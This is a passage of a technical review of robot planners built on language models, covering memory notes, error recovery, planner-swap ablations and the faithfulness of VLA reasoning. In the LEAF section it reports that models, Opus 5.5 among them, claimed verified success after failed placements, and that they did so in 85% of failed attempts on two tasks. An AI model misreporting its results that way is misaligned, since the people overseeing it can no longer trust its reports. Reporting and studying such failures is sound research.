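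At each decision, the planner reads the request $l$, the current observation $o_t$ and its previous note $m_{t-1}$. It writes a new note $m_t$ and a short instruction $u_t$. A VLA based on π0.5 then produces the next 30 actions, $a_t$:

$$\pi(a_t, u_t, m_t \mid o_t, m_{t-1}, l) = \pi_{\text{low}}(a_t \mid o_t, u_t)\;\pi_{\text{high}}(u_t, m_t \mid o_t, m_{t-1}, l)$$

The VLA never receives the note, so the note can affect movement only through the instruction. While a step is in progress, the note keeps details such as the object's colour and location. Once the step is complete, the planner shortens the note to a past-tense phrase and adds the next step. A vision-language model wrote the notes and instructions for the training examples, using video frames and human labels of the skill being performed.

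The only ablation compares this system with ordinary π0.5, using progress scores based on the stages completed.

| Task | Average progress, π0.5 | With notes | Last stage, π0.5 | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a radio (simulated) | 30.0% | 40.0% | 10% | 20% |
| Sort one package (simulated) | 41.7% | 63.9% | 25% | 25% |
| Sort four packages (simulated) | 31.3% | 46.9% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Put a block on a plate (real robot) | 62.5% | 66.3% | 50% | 55% |

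The notes seem to help the robot keep track of its progress through the task. Without them, π0.5 picked up the radio and went straight to putting it down. With the notes, the system recorded that it had to press the button next, but the press succeeded in only 10% of trials because the robot often couldn't make the right contact. On the real robot, the notes sometimes recorded a failed grasp, after which the robot opened its gripper and tried again. The real robot succeeded one more time in 20 trials with the notes than without them.

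It's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from memory. The system with notes also has a separately trained planner, which ordinary π0.5 lacks. In the single-package task, success at following the package rose from 50% to 100%, even though there is almost nothing to remember at this first stage. The success rate at the last stage didn't change. A fairer ablation would keep the new planner and erase its notes before each decision.

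A planner that rewrites its own notes can also lose information. *LogLook* (Jiang, Tong and Bing, 2026) tested this with GPT-6 Astra on simulated tasks that depend on memory. In one episode, the model had to lift a cube five times and then press a button. It left one lift out of the count in its note, so it lifted the cube a sixth time. LogLook instead uses software to record every executed action and the state of the gripper afterwards, and it keeps all the model's earlier notes.

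Over 256 episodes, success was almost the same with the log (92.6%) as with a single rewritten note (91.4%). But the rewritten note led to 12 failures and the log to 4, not counting cases where the motion-planning software found no path. An unreliable executor can hide an improvement in the planner. With π0.5 as the executor, both kinds of memory had a success rate of 81.2%, because missed grasps and other execution errors decided nearly all the episodes in which the results differed.

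### Which errors feedback repairs

Current models are good at recovering from simple errors. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish *slips*, such as a missed grasp, from *traps*, where the obvious strategy can't work. One of their simulated tasks has a lock that turns only anticlockwise, and another has a card too thin to grasp until the robot slides it over the edge of a board. GPT-6 Astra completed 50% of the tasks on its first attempt, and in 87% of those successes it made an error and corrected it.

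After a failed attempt, the scene could be reset for up to two retries. On tasks that allowed resets, Astra's success rate was 45% after one attempt. After three attempts, it rose to 62% if the model began each retry with no memory of earlier attempts, and to 86% if it kept its history. Some of the improvement therefore comes from retrying, but more comes from using information from the failed attempts.

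The model also has to work out why it failed. Telling Claude Opus 5.5 the hidden cause raised its recovery rate from 43% to 93%, so it could usually carry out the repair once it understood the problem. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) finds that models may repeat an attempt without correcting it when they aren't told how the actual movement differed from the requested one. Huang, Zhao and colleagues add that feedback helps when it addresses the specific obstacle, which a bare "success: no" often doesn't do.

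Two kinds of failure were especially persistent in LEAF. When a later action undid a completed step, such as knocking a block off its mark, models restored all the lost progress in at most a third of those attempts. They had usually marked the step as complete and didn't check it again. Models also explained away warning signs. In one task, Opus 5.5 lowered a cube towards a box with a transparent lid and noticed that the arm had stopped early. It assumed that the cube had reached the bottom, let go, and later reported the placement as verified. On this task and a similar one, models reported success in 85% of their failed attempts. Asking Opus 5.5 to verify every condition raised its success rate only from 0% to 13%, since a transparent lid is hard to see and touching the surface with the gripper would have been a better test than looking again.

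Xie and colleagues turned these findings into a prompt that instructs the model to test its assumptions with small, reversible movements, recheck finished steps, and change at least one important physical choice before retrying. With GPT-6.1-Sol, the prompt raised the success rate within three attempts from 75% to 90%, but the first-attempt rate only from 47.5% to 52.5%.

LEAF was entirely simulated, but simulation may be a fair guide for this kind of test. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on 16 household tasks in matching real and simulated settings, with three trials of each. Ten tasks had the same number of successes in both settings, and the other six differed by one. On the real robot, Astra succeeded in 80.0% of trials that mainly required choosing where to make contact and lining things up, and in 47.6% of those that required controlling force during contact. It failed every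 trial that required controlling force while changing its points of contact. A planner that gets feedback only after each command probably can't correct its grip quickly enough for such tasks, even if it correctly identifies what went wrong.

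## Experiments that change the planner and keep the motor policy

A robot can fail a task because the plan was bad or because the motor policy carried it out badly, and the success rate of the whole system doesn't show which. One way to find out is to change only the planner and keep the motor policy, the tasks and the starting conditions the same. In the earlier formula, $p(z \mid r)$ changes while $p(x \mid z)$ stays fixed. Any difference in success that is too large to be chance must then come from the planner.

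The size of the difference still depends on the policy. Suppose the plan is correct with probability $q$ and the policy successfully carries out a correct plan with probability $e$, so the task succeeds with probability $qe$. Improving $q$ from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 28.5 percentage points when $e = 0.95$, but only 9 when $e = 0.3$. If the policy's actions don't depend on its instructions, a problem covered in the next section, changing the planner makes no difference.

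A very good planner is also useful for testing what the motor policy can do. If the policy completes a task with one planner, it can do that task, so another planner's failure on the same task is probably a planning failure.

Most of the planners in the experiments below are orchestrators, so swapping one for another changes how well the system interprets the scene, which step it picks and how quickly it reacts, all at once.

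### Six planners, one humanoid

The widest comparison is in *Beyond Decoupled Control*, from November 2026. Its humanoid system, HumiAct, uses a single VLA for both walking and handling objects, and a tracking controller keeps the robot balanced. Six planners each directed this policy through the same 15 obstacle routes in a simulated copy of an indoor workspace. About every 1.5 seconds, the planner received all observations from the episode so far and chose whether to keep the current instruction, move to the next one or revise the rest of the plan.

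| Planner | Routes finished | Success rate | 95% interval | Routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14 of 15 | 93.3% | 70–99% | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11 | 73.3% | 48–89% | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (the default) | 8 | 53.3% | 30–75% | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 46.7% | 25–70% | 6 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 3 | 20.0% | 7–45% | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 6.7% | 1–30% | 1 |

(The paper has no intervals for the planners. These use Wilson's method, which suits small samples, and treat the routes as independent.)

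The intervals are wide, but those for the best and worst planners are far from overlapping. Planners next to each other in the table are much harder to tell apart. Every planner had the same routes, so a comparison between two of them depends only on the routes that one finished and the other didn't. Astra finished three more routes than GPT-6.1 Sol, so these routes split 3 to 0 or 4 to 1 in Astra's favour. Two equally good planners would produce a split at least that uneven 25% to 38% of the time. Between Astra and Terra, the split is 6 to 0 or 7 to 1, and equally good planners would produce one at least that uneven 3% to 7% of the time. This suggests that Astra is better than Terra, but Astra was the best of six planners, and the best of a group has usually had some luck.

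Terra failed on seven routes. The same policy reached the goal on at least six of them when Astra chose the instructions, so most of Terra's failures could have been avoided without changing the policy. Terra might also have succeeded on a few of the seven on a second attempt, since a small difference in timing can decide whether the robot clears an obstacle.

Astra finished more routes than Terra, but on the routes each finished, their paths were about equally direct. The paper also reports success weighted by path length, which scores each finished route as the reference distance divided by the distance walked (at most 1) and each failure as zero. Astra scored 0.716 and Terra 0.410. Dividing each score by the planner's success rate gives its average over finished routes, which is about 0.77 for both.

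### Collisions and exposure

The worst planners seem to do best in the collision column. The paper attributes this to exposure, since a robot can hit an obstacle only if it gets near one. GPT-5.6 Luna had a single collision because its robot rarely got past the obstacle, while the better planners took the robot through narrow gaps and accumulated brief contacts.

Exposure explains why Luna's score looks good, but it doesn't make the collisions harmless. A collision here is any contact above 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, and a route with a collision can still count as a success. Astra had collisions on six routes but failed only one route, so at least five of its successes included a collision. If success required having no collisions, Astra would have succeeded on eight or nine routes.

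The published totals don't show whether Terra's seven collisions happened on failed or successful routes, so it could have had anywhere from one to eight collision-free successes. If only collision-free routes count as successes, Astra's lead over Terra might be large or almost nothing. This stricter definition is probably the better one for a robot walking past people or glassware.

### How much of this is planning

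Astra used low reasoning effort, GPT-6.1 Sol used high, and the other four planners used their defaults. Extra reasoning can't explain Astra's lead, but the ranking might change if every model had the same reasoning budget.

The task also needs little planning in the Blocksworld sense. On these routes, the planner mostly has to judge from images where the obstacle is and when to turn. The paper calls the best two models stronger "visual-spatial planners". A model could do well on this task and still leave out a step when asked to clean a fridge.

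The paper also reports the opposite experiment, which kept Terra as the planner and changed the policy. The four policies each finished between five and eight routes, while the six planners finished between one and 14. On these routes, the choice of planner therefore made more difference than the choice of policy. But the policies were similar, with the same architecture and much of the same training data, whereas the planners ranged from weak to very strong. Including a worse policy, such as one that regularly fell over, would have reversed the comparison.

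A better planner would probably help less with handling objects. HumiAct's policy succeeded in 36% of trials that involved only manipulation. In 32 trials that combined walking to an object with handling it, the robot reached the right area 18 times and finished the task five times. If a perfect planner had brought it there every time, and the robot had then succeeded at the same rate, it would have finished the task about nine times. A planner could improve on that by choosing a better place to stand, since the paper attributes many of the failures to small errors in position on arrival.

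### Where the failures went in Gemini Robotics 1.5

For long manipulation tasks, the best evidence is an ablation in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team. (The company has since followed this system with Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5.) The team compared three systems on eight tasks, four on each of two robots with two arms:

- **No orchestrator:** the VLA works alone, writing short thoughts about its next movement before it acts.
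- **General orchestrator:** Gemini 2.5 Flash divides the task into steps, instructs the VLA and decides when each step is done.
- **Specialised orchestrator:** Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 does the same job. It is a version of Gemini with extra training in *embodied reasoning*, which includes judging spatial relations, planning tasks and estimating progress.

The tasks included packing a suitcase, swapping two objects and putting blocks in a drawer in nine steps. In another task, the robot had to place in a basket everything that a vegetarian with a nut allergy couldn't eat. The team alternated between the systems on the same robot so that changes in lighting or wear would affect each system equally.

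The VLA alone had a progress score of at most 44%. With the specialised orchestrator, the score was often near 80%, and on the more complex tasks it was nearly double the score with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of these scores are generous. In the allergy task, for example, a robot gets a third of the points for avoiding unrelated actions, so one that never moved would apparently score 33%. The VLA alone was also at a disadvantage on three tasks that need a web search, which the orchestrators could run but it presumably couldn't.

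The cleanest comparison is between the two orchestrators, because both used the same VLA. The team sorted the failures by cause. A *planning* failure is a wrong plan or instruction, a *success detection* failure is ending a step too early or too late, and an *action* failure is the VLA not completing the step. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

| Cause | Rate, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rate, Robotics-ER 1.5 | Share of failures, Flash | Share of failures, ER |
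|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 25.5% | 9% | 57% | 41% |
| Success detection | 6% | 4% | 13% | 18% |
| Action | 13% | 9% | 29% | 41% |
| All failures | 44.5% | 22% | | |

These rates are apparently percentages of subtasks, not tasks. The published table is headed "Subtask failure modes", and the definitions refer to subtasks. The progress scores fit this reading, because a system that fails 22% of subtasks completes 78%, which is close to the scores near 80%.

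A 22% failure rate per subtask is much worse than 22% per task. If errors were independent and the robot couldn't recover from them, a task with four subtasks would succeed 37% of the time with the specialised orchestrator and 9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With nine subtasks, the specialised orchestrator would succeed about 11% of the time. The real figures are better because the robot can recover from some errors, but these systems still weren't reliable on long tasks.

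The table doesn't list how many subtasks the team counted, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for its percentages. The total might also differ between the two systems. If a subtask is a step chosen by the orchestrator, an orchestrator that divides the work into smaller steps would have more subtasks and therefore a lower failure rate for the same number of mistakes.

### Who gets the blame

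With the better orchestrator, the share of failures caused by planning fell from 57% to 41%, while the share caused by action rose from 29% to 41%. The VLA's failure rate fell from 13% of subtasks to 9%, but its share of failures rose because planning failures fell faster. A claim such as "most failures come from planning" therefore applies only to the planner and policy tested, and may stop being true if either is replaced.

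The fall in action failures is odd, because the VLA didn't change. With fewer planning failures, action failures should have risen, since the VLA had more correct instructions to carry out. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 74.5% of subtasks had no planning failure, and the VLA failed on 17% of those, or 13% of all subtasks. At the same rate, it would have failed on about 16% of all subtasks with the specialised orchestrator, but it failed on 9%.

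Chance could explain some of this. The specialised orchestrator may also have given instructions that were easier to carry out, for example by naming objects more precisely or moving them in a better order. If so, Gemini 2.5 Flash's instructions partly caused some of the failures that the team labelled "action". The policy can fail on a correct instruction because of how it is phrased, and a person sorting failures from video would probably label that an action failure.

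Changing the planner avoids this problem because it measures the planner's effect on all kinds of failure together. By this measure, the better orchestrator reduced failures by 22.5 points: 16.5 in planning, 2 in success detection and 4 in action. Counting only the failures labelled as planning would have missed about a quarter of the benefit.

Embodied training plausibly explains the improvement, because the two orchestrators are otherwise similar. They averaged 73.8 and 73.1 on three general benchmarks covering science questions, coding and image understanding. On 15 embodied reasoning benchmarks, the specialised model scored 59.6, compared with 51.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The difference was largest for pointing to locations in an image, a skill that would help an orchestrator tell a robot which object to pick up.

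A stronger general model might have done as well as the specialised one. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.5 on the general benchmarks, but the team didn't use it as an orchestrator. It beat the specialised model in Butter-Bench, the delivery test with an armless robot. That test involved more navigation and social judgement than object handling, so the results are compatible, but they make it hard to claim that embodied training helps with every kind of robot planning.

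### Trained, general and human planners

The company Physical Intelligence has run similar comparisons in which one of the planners is a person. In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) used the VLA π0 as the policy and trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to instruct it. The planner picks a new instruction every second, or immediately if the user interrupts. The three tasks were clearing a table, making a sandwich and collecting groceries from a shelf.

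The requests were harder than the task names suggest. A user might ask the robot to clear away only the trash, mention an allergy to pickles, or say "that's not trash" while the robot is holding a bowl. To prepare the planner for such requests, Shi and colleagues divided recordings of the robot into short labelled skills, such as "pick up KitKat". They then gave each image to a larger model, which generated something a user might have said just before, such as a request for something sweet. The planner learned to predict the skill from the generated request.

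A person who didn't know which system was running scored 20 trials per task for each system. *Instruction accuracy* is the share of instructions that fit both the request and the scene, and *task progress* is the share of objects that end up in the right place. On average, the trained planner's instruction accuracy was more than 40% higher than that of GPT-4o, a much larger general model. Once the robot started moving, GPT-4o's instructions often stopped fitting the situation. It told the robot to pick up a new object while the gripper was full, once produced the instruction "pick up bermuda triangle", and labeled every object a plate or a spoon.

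An expert human planner did better than both, and the policy carried out that person's instructions almost flawlessly. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute the failures mainly to reasoning rather than movement. This is the same inference as with Astra on the obstacle routes, and it seems sound for these tasks. But the policy had practised the individual skills many times, so reasoning may not be the main obstacle when the movements are new.

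*π0.5* (2025) repeated the comparison with a different design and got a different ranking. It uses a single model as both planner and motor policy. The model first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the pillow", and then generates movements to carry it out. In mock rooms that weren't in the training data, the robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and made a bed. The standard test was ten trials per task, scored by the share of points earned for partial steps.

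| Planner | *Hi Robot*, with π0 as the policy | *π0.5* |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by the developer | Behind the human | Best |
| Expert human | Best | Behind the trained planner and no planner |
| None, but the policy learned from the planner's data | 34% and 19% behind the trained planner | Second |
| General model | GPT-4o, well behind the trained planner | GPT-4, last |

(For the third row of the Hi Robot column, the first figure appears to be for instruction accuracy and the second for task progress.)

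In *π0.5*, the trained planner outperformed the human expert who was meant to set an upper limit on performance. A person choosing instructions in real time may react late or use words that the policy handles less well. The planner was trained on recordings of the same kind of robot, including examples in which experts talked the robot through a task. These examples made up only about 11% of the planning data for mobile robots, but leaving them out made performance significantly worse. An expert's score therefore measures how well that person can direct a particular policy, and it may underestimate what the policy could do with perfect instructions.

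The company has since made more use of human coaching. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, a person can talk the later model π0.7 through a new task step by step. Recordings of this coaching can then be used to train a planner to direct the task without human help.

### When no planner does nearly as well

The most surprising result in *π0.5* is that the version with no planner at run time came second. It passed the request, such as "place the dishes in the sink", directly to the policy, and it beat the versions that used GPT-4 or a human expert as the planner.

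The policy in this version had still learned from examples of subtasks, and those examples seem to be what mattered. A version with neither a planner nor subtask examples in its training did significantly worse. The researchers conclude that much of the benefit of planning comes from the training data and remains when the planner is switched off. A policy that has learned which subtasks make up a job can apparently go through them without writing them down. But leaving out the examples also changes the policy, so the comparison with that version doesn't isolate the planner's effect.

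The tasks differed in how much they depended on the planner. Planning and its training data were important for putting items in a drawer. The choice of planner made little difference for laundry, perhaps because the task is just to pick up one piece of clothing and put it in a basket. (The paper lists dishes both as a task that depends on planning and as one that is less sensitive to it. The second mention may have been meant to be making the bed.) An explicit planner can even interfere with a task. The researchers saw theirs make the robot open and close a drawer several times while putting things away.

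In Hi Robot, by contrast, removing the separate planner hurt performance even when the policy had learned from the same invented requests. The robot often reverted to clearing everything from the table, whatever the user had asked for. I think the requests explain most of the difference. Given "Place the dishes in the sink", a policy that sees a sink and some dishes would do that anyway, but "Bus only the yellowish things" requires it to skip most of a routine it has practised. The planner also rechecks the request every second. The π0.5 paper acknowledges that its model handles relatively simple prompts, so its result doesn't show that planners are unnecessary for complicated ones.

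The size of the gap in Hi Robot is less certain than its direction. A policy without a planner writes no instructions, so the rater had to guess its intention from its movements to score instruction accuracy. This also makes such a policy easy to recognise, which weakens the blinding. Task progress doesn't have this problem, and its gap was smaller, at 19% compared with 34% for instruction accuracy.

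### What else changes with the planner

Swapping planners is a fair comparison only if the planners work under similar conditions. In both of Physical Intelligence's experiments, the trained planner had an advantage because it had learned from the same labelled skills as the policy, so it already used the phrases the policy knew best. Animation research has a similar problem separating the effect of planning from that of paraphrase. To reduce the advantage, the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-4 a list of the most common skill labels to choose from. The list helps with wording, but not with knowing which skills work well on this robot or what a half-finished grasp looks like from its wrist camera.

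A planner's speed also affects the results. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that slow models struggled in a success detection test that accounted for response time, because the scene had often changed before they answered. If a planner judged every image correctly but three seconds late, the robot would continue with a step it had already finished, and an observer would record a success detection failure. In Hi Robot, the trained planner was small enough to run on one or two consumer graphics cards, while GPT-4o ran remotely, so delay could explain some of GPT-4o's disadvantage. On the simulated obstacle routes, a slow planner would lose nothing if the simulator waited for its answer, but a real humanoid would have to keep walking or stop.

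The developers also have a stake in some of these results. Google DeepMind found that its specialised orchestrator beat its general one, and Physical Intelligence twice found that its own planner beat one from OpenAI. Both companies chose the tasks and wrote the prompts, and a developer naturally spends more time on the planner it is building. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the blind scoring and alternating trials do help guard against bias. The HumiAct team had less reason to favour any planner, since it built none of the six.

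The tests are also small, covering 15 routes in one simulated workspace, eight tasks for Gemini Robotics 1.5, three for Hi Robot and four for π0.5. More trials of the same task make its score more precise, but they don't show how a planner would do on other tasks. The result for π0.5 might have been quite different if all four tasks had been like the drawer task, or all like the laundry task.

The general planners that did worse than specialised ones were GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now well out of date. GPT-6 Astra, also a general model, finished 14 of 15 routes, compared with eight for GPT-5.6 Terra. The routes are simpler than packing a suitcase, and they came with a policy that responds to short commands. Still, I wouldn't assume that a planner needs special training for robots just because it did in 2025.

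## Experiments on whether the motor policy follows the plan

HumiAct's robot finished between 1 and 14 obstacle routes depending on which planner it used, so its motor policy must have responded to the planner's instructions. Other policies may not respond to the plan, because many also receive the original request and the camera images and can learn to act from those alone.

A motor policy can easily learn to ignore the plan during training. Suppose every demonstration of "put the carrot on the plate" shows one carrot and one plate. The images and the instruction then determine nearly everything in the plan, so a policy that ignores the plan can predict the demonstrated actions almost as well as one that uses it. The robot might then succeed often while displaying sensible plans that have no effect on its actions.

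*Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for the mismatch between a written plan and what the robot does. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *functional* reasoning, which improves performance, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the policy chooses its action.

To test whether a model's actions faithfully follow its plan, an experiment should change the plan and keep everything else the same. For example, if someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the reasoning of a faithful driving model, the car should turn right. Checking that the plan and the action agree isn't enough, because both depend on the same images and will often agree even if neither affects the other.

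### Editing a robot's reasoning

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether DeepThinkVLA, a VLA with 2.9 billion parameters, follows its own written reasoning. The model writes a short chain-of-thought before each group of ten actions, then generates the actions from the images, the instruction and the reasoning. Because the reasoning is ordinary text, the researchers could replace it before the model generated the actions.

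The edit swaps object names consistently throughout the text, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". It was applied to the instruction, the reasoning or both on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks, with 600 episodes per condition.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction, then swapped | 76.5% |
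| Swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Swapping the instruction lowered success to 11.5%, and supplying correct reasoning for the original task raised it to 59.3%. All ten tasks improved, with gains ranging from 10 points for putting a wine bottle on a rack to 87 for turning on the stove. The reasoning was the only part of the policy's input that identified the original goal, so the policy's actions must depend on what the reasoning contains.

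Before the run, Trinh and colleagues predicted that correct reasoning would bring success back to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it remained 38 points below. The wrong instruction may still have influenced the actions directly, or the policy may have handled two conflicting texts badly.

The size of the recovery is also hard to interpret because replacing the reasoning both removes incorrect text and adds correct text. A test with no reasoning would have separated the two effects. The replacement also duplicated the markers around the reasoning, and the team didn't measure whether this affected success.

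When the instruction was correct, swapping objects in the reasoning lowered performance by 20.8 points. That average may understate the effect of naming a wrong object that is in the scene, because most of the replacement names refer to objects that aren't in the LIBERO-Goal scene. In five observed episodes of the stove task with swapped reasoning, the robot still turned on the stove when the reasoning mentioned a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was there. In both episodes that mentioned cream cheese, which was on the table, the robot failed and went for it instead. It would make sense for the policy to ignore a target it can't see, but five episodes of one task are only weak evidence of this.

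### Why the effect depends on the scene

Before the main experiment, the team had swapped objects in the reasoning on all four LIBERO suites, with the instruction left correct. The cost varied widely:

| Suite | What the tasks have in common | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | One scene, ten different goals | 19.3 points |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Always a bowl onto a plate, with two identical bowls to choose from | 6.2 |
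| LIBERO-Long | Nine scenes for ten tasks | 4.7 |
| LIBERO-Object | A different scene for each task, always an object into a basket | 3.2 |

In LIBERO-Goal, the same image could be the start of opening a drawer, turning on the stove or putting the bowl on a plate, so only the text identifies the task. In LIBERO-Object and nearly all of LIBERO-Long, each scene has only one task, so a policy trained on those scenes could recognise the task from the image. Wrong text then has much less influence. This explanation fits the pattern well, but the team didn't test it statistically, and the four suites also differ in other ways.

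A policy could therefore look unfaithful on one benchmark and faithful on another. Real homes probably fall in between. When a table has dirty dishes on it, a robot might need to clear everything, wash only the glasses or lay another place, but one of those jobs may be far more common in the training data.

Policies also differ in whether they follow the reasoning or the instruction. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment called TRAP, which gave policies reasoning for one task and an instruction for another. GraspVLA completed the task in the reasoning in 94% of trials and never completed the task in the instruction. DeepThinkVLA seems to use both the reasoning and the instruction.

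### Waypoints that made no difference

In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a robot system from π0.5 and found that part of its plan had almost no effect on its actions. The system's planner writes up to seven *waypoints*, each with a target position for the arm, a gripper state and a duration. A smaller network, the *action expert*, generates the movement to each waypoint and can also use the planner's encoding of the images and the instruction.

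To test whether the target positions mattered, the team replaced each one with the arm's current position, which amounts to a plan to stay put. They compared the effect on the actions with the effect of the random noise from which the expert generates movement. If $a(q,\epsilon)$ is the movement for target $q$ and noise $\epsilon$, and $q_0$ is the current position, the sensitivity is

$$S = \frac{\operatorname{median}\,\lVert a(q_0,\epsilon) - a(q,\epsilon)\rVert}{\operatorname{median}\,\lVert a(q,\epsilon') - a(q,\epsilon)\rVert}$$

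Erasing the target changed the movement 0.6% as much as drawing new noise did. On the same scale, changing the instruction had an effect of 158% and changing the main camera image had an effect of 281%, so the expert was responding to its other inputs. Over 500 episodes of LIBERO-Long, the success rate was 91.0% both with the targets intact and with them erased.

One attempted remedy was to strengthen the expert's connection to the target by feeding the displacement from the current position to the target into every layer of the network. This raised sensitivity to 348% but reduced success to 15%. The displacement is nearly the sum of the movements the expert has to produce, so during training the expert could get a low error by spreading the displacement over the available steps, with little use of the images. It then lacked the visual corrections it needed when carrying out the planner's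 own targets.

Their solution, *normalized goal modulation*, keeps the strong connection but restricts it in three ways:

- The connection is active only during the early, coarse part of denoising, which leaves the final adjustments to the other inputs.
- Training adds random errors to the target, so the expert has to check it against the images.
- Training leaves out the target 15% of the time, so the expert also learns to work without one.

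| Connection to the target | Sensitivity to the target | Response to images, relative to the original | Success | Drop when targets are erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0 points |
| Strong, unrestricted | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 |
| Normalized goal modulation | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 |

(The unrestricted version used a slower planner than the other two.)

The target now affects the movement, and the expert still responds to the camera images. But the new version would still succeed about 89% of the time with a plan to stay put, so the images and instruction are apparently enough for most episodes. The team trained each version only once, and the noise added in training might have helped for reasons unrelated to the plan. On a real two-armed robot, successes rose from 46 to 51 out of 60 trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

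A policy can follow its plan too closely. The strictest definition from Foutter and colleagues allows the scene to affect the action only through the reasoning. A robot arm built that way couldn't use its camera to correct a target that was two centimetres off. The plan should probably determine which object to move and where to put it, while the images determine the exact movement.

A plan also has to arrive in time to be useful. The original planner wrote each number in a waypoint separately and took 1,094 milliseconds per plan on the real robot. The arms moved for about half a second before they needed another plan, so they were in motion 29% of the time. Writing each whole waypoint in one step cut planning time to 125 milliseconds and raised the share of time in motion to 66%. The average success rate across the LIBERO suites fell by less than one percentage point.

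### Three explanations for why reasoning helps

Reasoning can improve a VLA's success rate even if the policy doesn't follow it. An improvement has at least three possible explanations. Writing more tokens gives the network more computation before it acts. Learning to predict the reasoning may improve the network's internal representations, for example by making it better at locating objects. Or the policy may use the plan.

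*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced *embodied chain-of-thought*, the method that prompted much of this research. The team trained the VLA OpenVLA to write a plan, the current subtask, a description of the next movement, and the positions of the gripper and objects in the image before it acts. Other models generated the training text for existing robot recordings, so the team needed no new demonstrations.

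Across 314 real-robot trials per system, reasoning raised average success from about 37% to 65%. A version that reasoned only about subtasks reached 48%, so much of the benefit came from text about positions and movements. However, the model had to write about 350 tokens per step, compared with 7 for ordinary OpenVLA.

The same experiment provides some evidence that the policy used its reasoning. On the hardest tasks, a person could interrupt once per trial with a comment such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to reflect the comment, and the policy kept the new text for five steps. Success rose from 32% to 80%, while OpenVLA without reasoning gained less from the same kind of help.

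*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale et al., 2025) tried to separate the explanations by varying when the model learned from reasoning and when it wrote out reasoning. The experiments used the simulated benchmark LIBERO-90 and real-robot tasks based on the Bridge dataset.

| Version | LIBERO-90 | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Reasoning in training and before each action | 76.6% | 77.5% |
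| Training on reasoning, then on actions; none written at run time | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Training on both together, with reasoning sometimes left out; none written at run time | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Empty tokens in place of reasoning | 63–64% | not tested |

Extra computation is the explanation with the least support. Adding empty tokens gave the network more computation but lowered success by almost four points. The result isn't conclusive, because a model with only about a billion parameters may be unable to use tokens that carry no information.

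Better representations explain much of the improvement from reasoning. Training on reasoning first and then on actions gave 59% of the full improvement on LIBERO-90 and 70% on Bridge, even though the robot wrote no reasoning when it acted. This agrees with the surprising result from π0.5, where the version without a planner at run time came second.

The reasoning written at run time seems to matter too, but only on the more varied tasks. The version trained to work with or without reasoning matched the full system on LIBERO-90 without writing any reasoning, but was 17 points behind on Bridge. Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning in LIBERO-90 varies so little that the network can learn it during training. On Bridge, a robot without written reasoning more often picked the wrong object or hit an obstacle, mistakes that text about positions and movements could plausibly prevent. With about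 111 trials per system on Bridge, the 17-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 8-point gap between the full system and the version that learned reasoning first could be.

Speed may still determine which version is practical. The version with full reasoning made only 1 to 1.2 decisions per second on a data-centre processor, while versions that generated no text made 3 to 4 on a consumer graphics card.

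A driving experiment shows that performance can improve without better reasoning. Foutter and colleagues compared, on 200 scenes, Nvidia's Alpamayo driving model before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often predicted a more accurate path even when its reasoning was no better, and sometimes when an annotator judged the reasoning worse. A more accurate path is therefore weak evidence of more accurate reasoning. The reasoning may still have affected the path, since nobody edited it to see whether the path would change.

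### Reasoning without readable text

Two newer systems replace written reasoning with a shorter form. One is *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to compress about 250 tokens of reasoning into six vectors. The model also predicts a rough path for the gripper, which guides a separate action model.

| System | LIBERO success | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-ThinkAct, 3 billion parameters | 89.7% | 805 ms |
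| ThinkAct, 3 billion parameters | 83.1% | 5,674 ms |
| ThinkAct, 7 billion parameters | 84.4% | 7,513 ms |

Compressed reasoning improves success less than the comparison with ThinkAct, an earlier system that reasons in text, suggests. The text-writing model from which Fast-ThinkAct learned scored 88.5%, and a version without chain-of-thought training scored 86.9%. The vectors are therefore at least about as useful as the text they replaced, but neither seems to add much on LIBERO. Using 30 or 100 vectors worked worse than using six, which is more evidence against extra computation as the main explanation.

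*Coarse-to-Control* (2026) expresses its plan as movement, much as Latent Motion Reasoning does in animation. Its model first writes tokens for a rough version of the coming movement, then tokens for the detailed actions. With the same tokenizer, adding a plan raised average success on LIBERO from 96.45% to 97.90%, or about 29 more successes in 2,000 episodes. The model used 42 planning tokens and took about a third as long per task as a system that first generated a picture of the goal.

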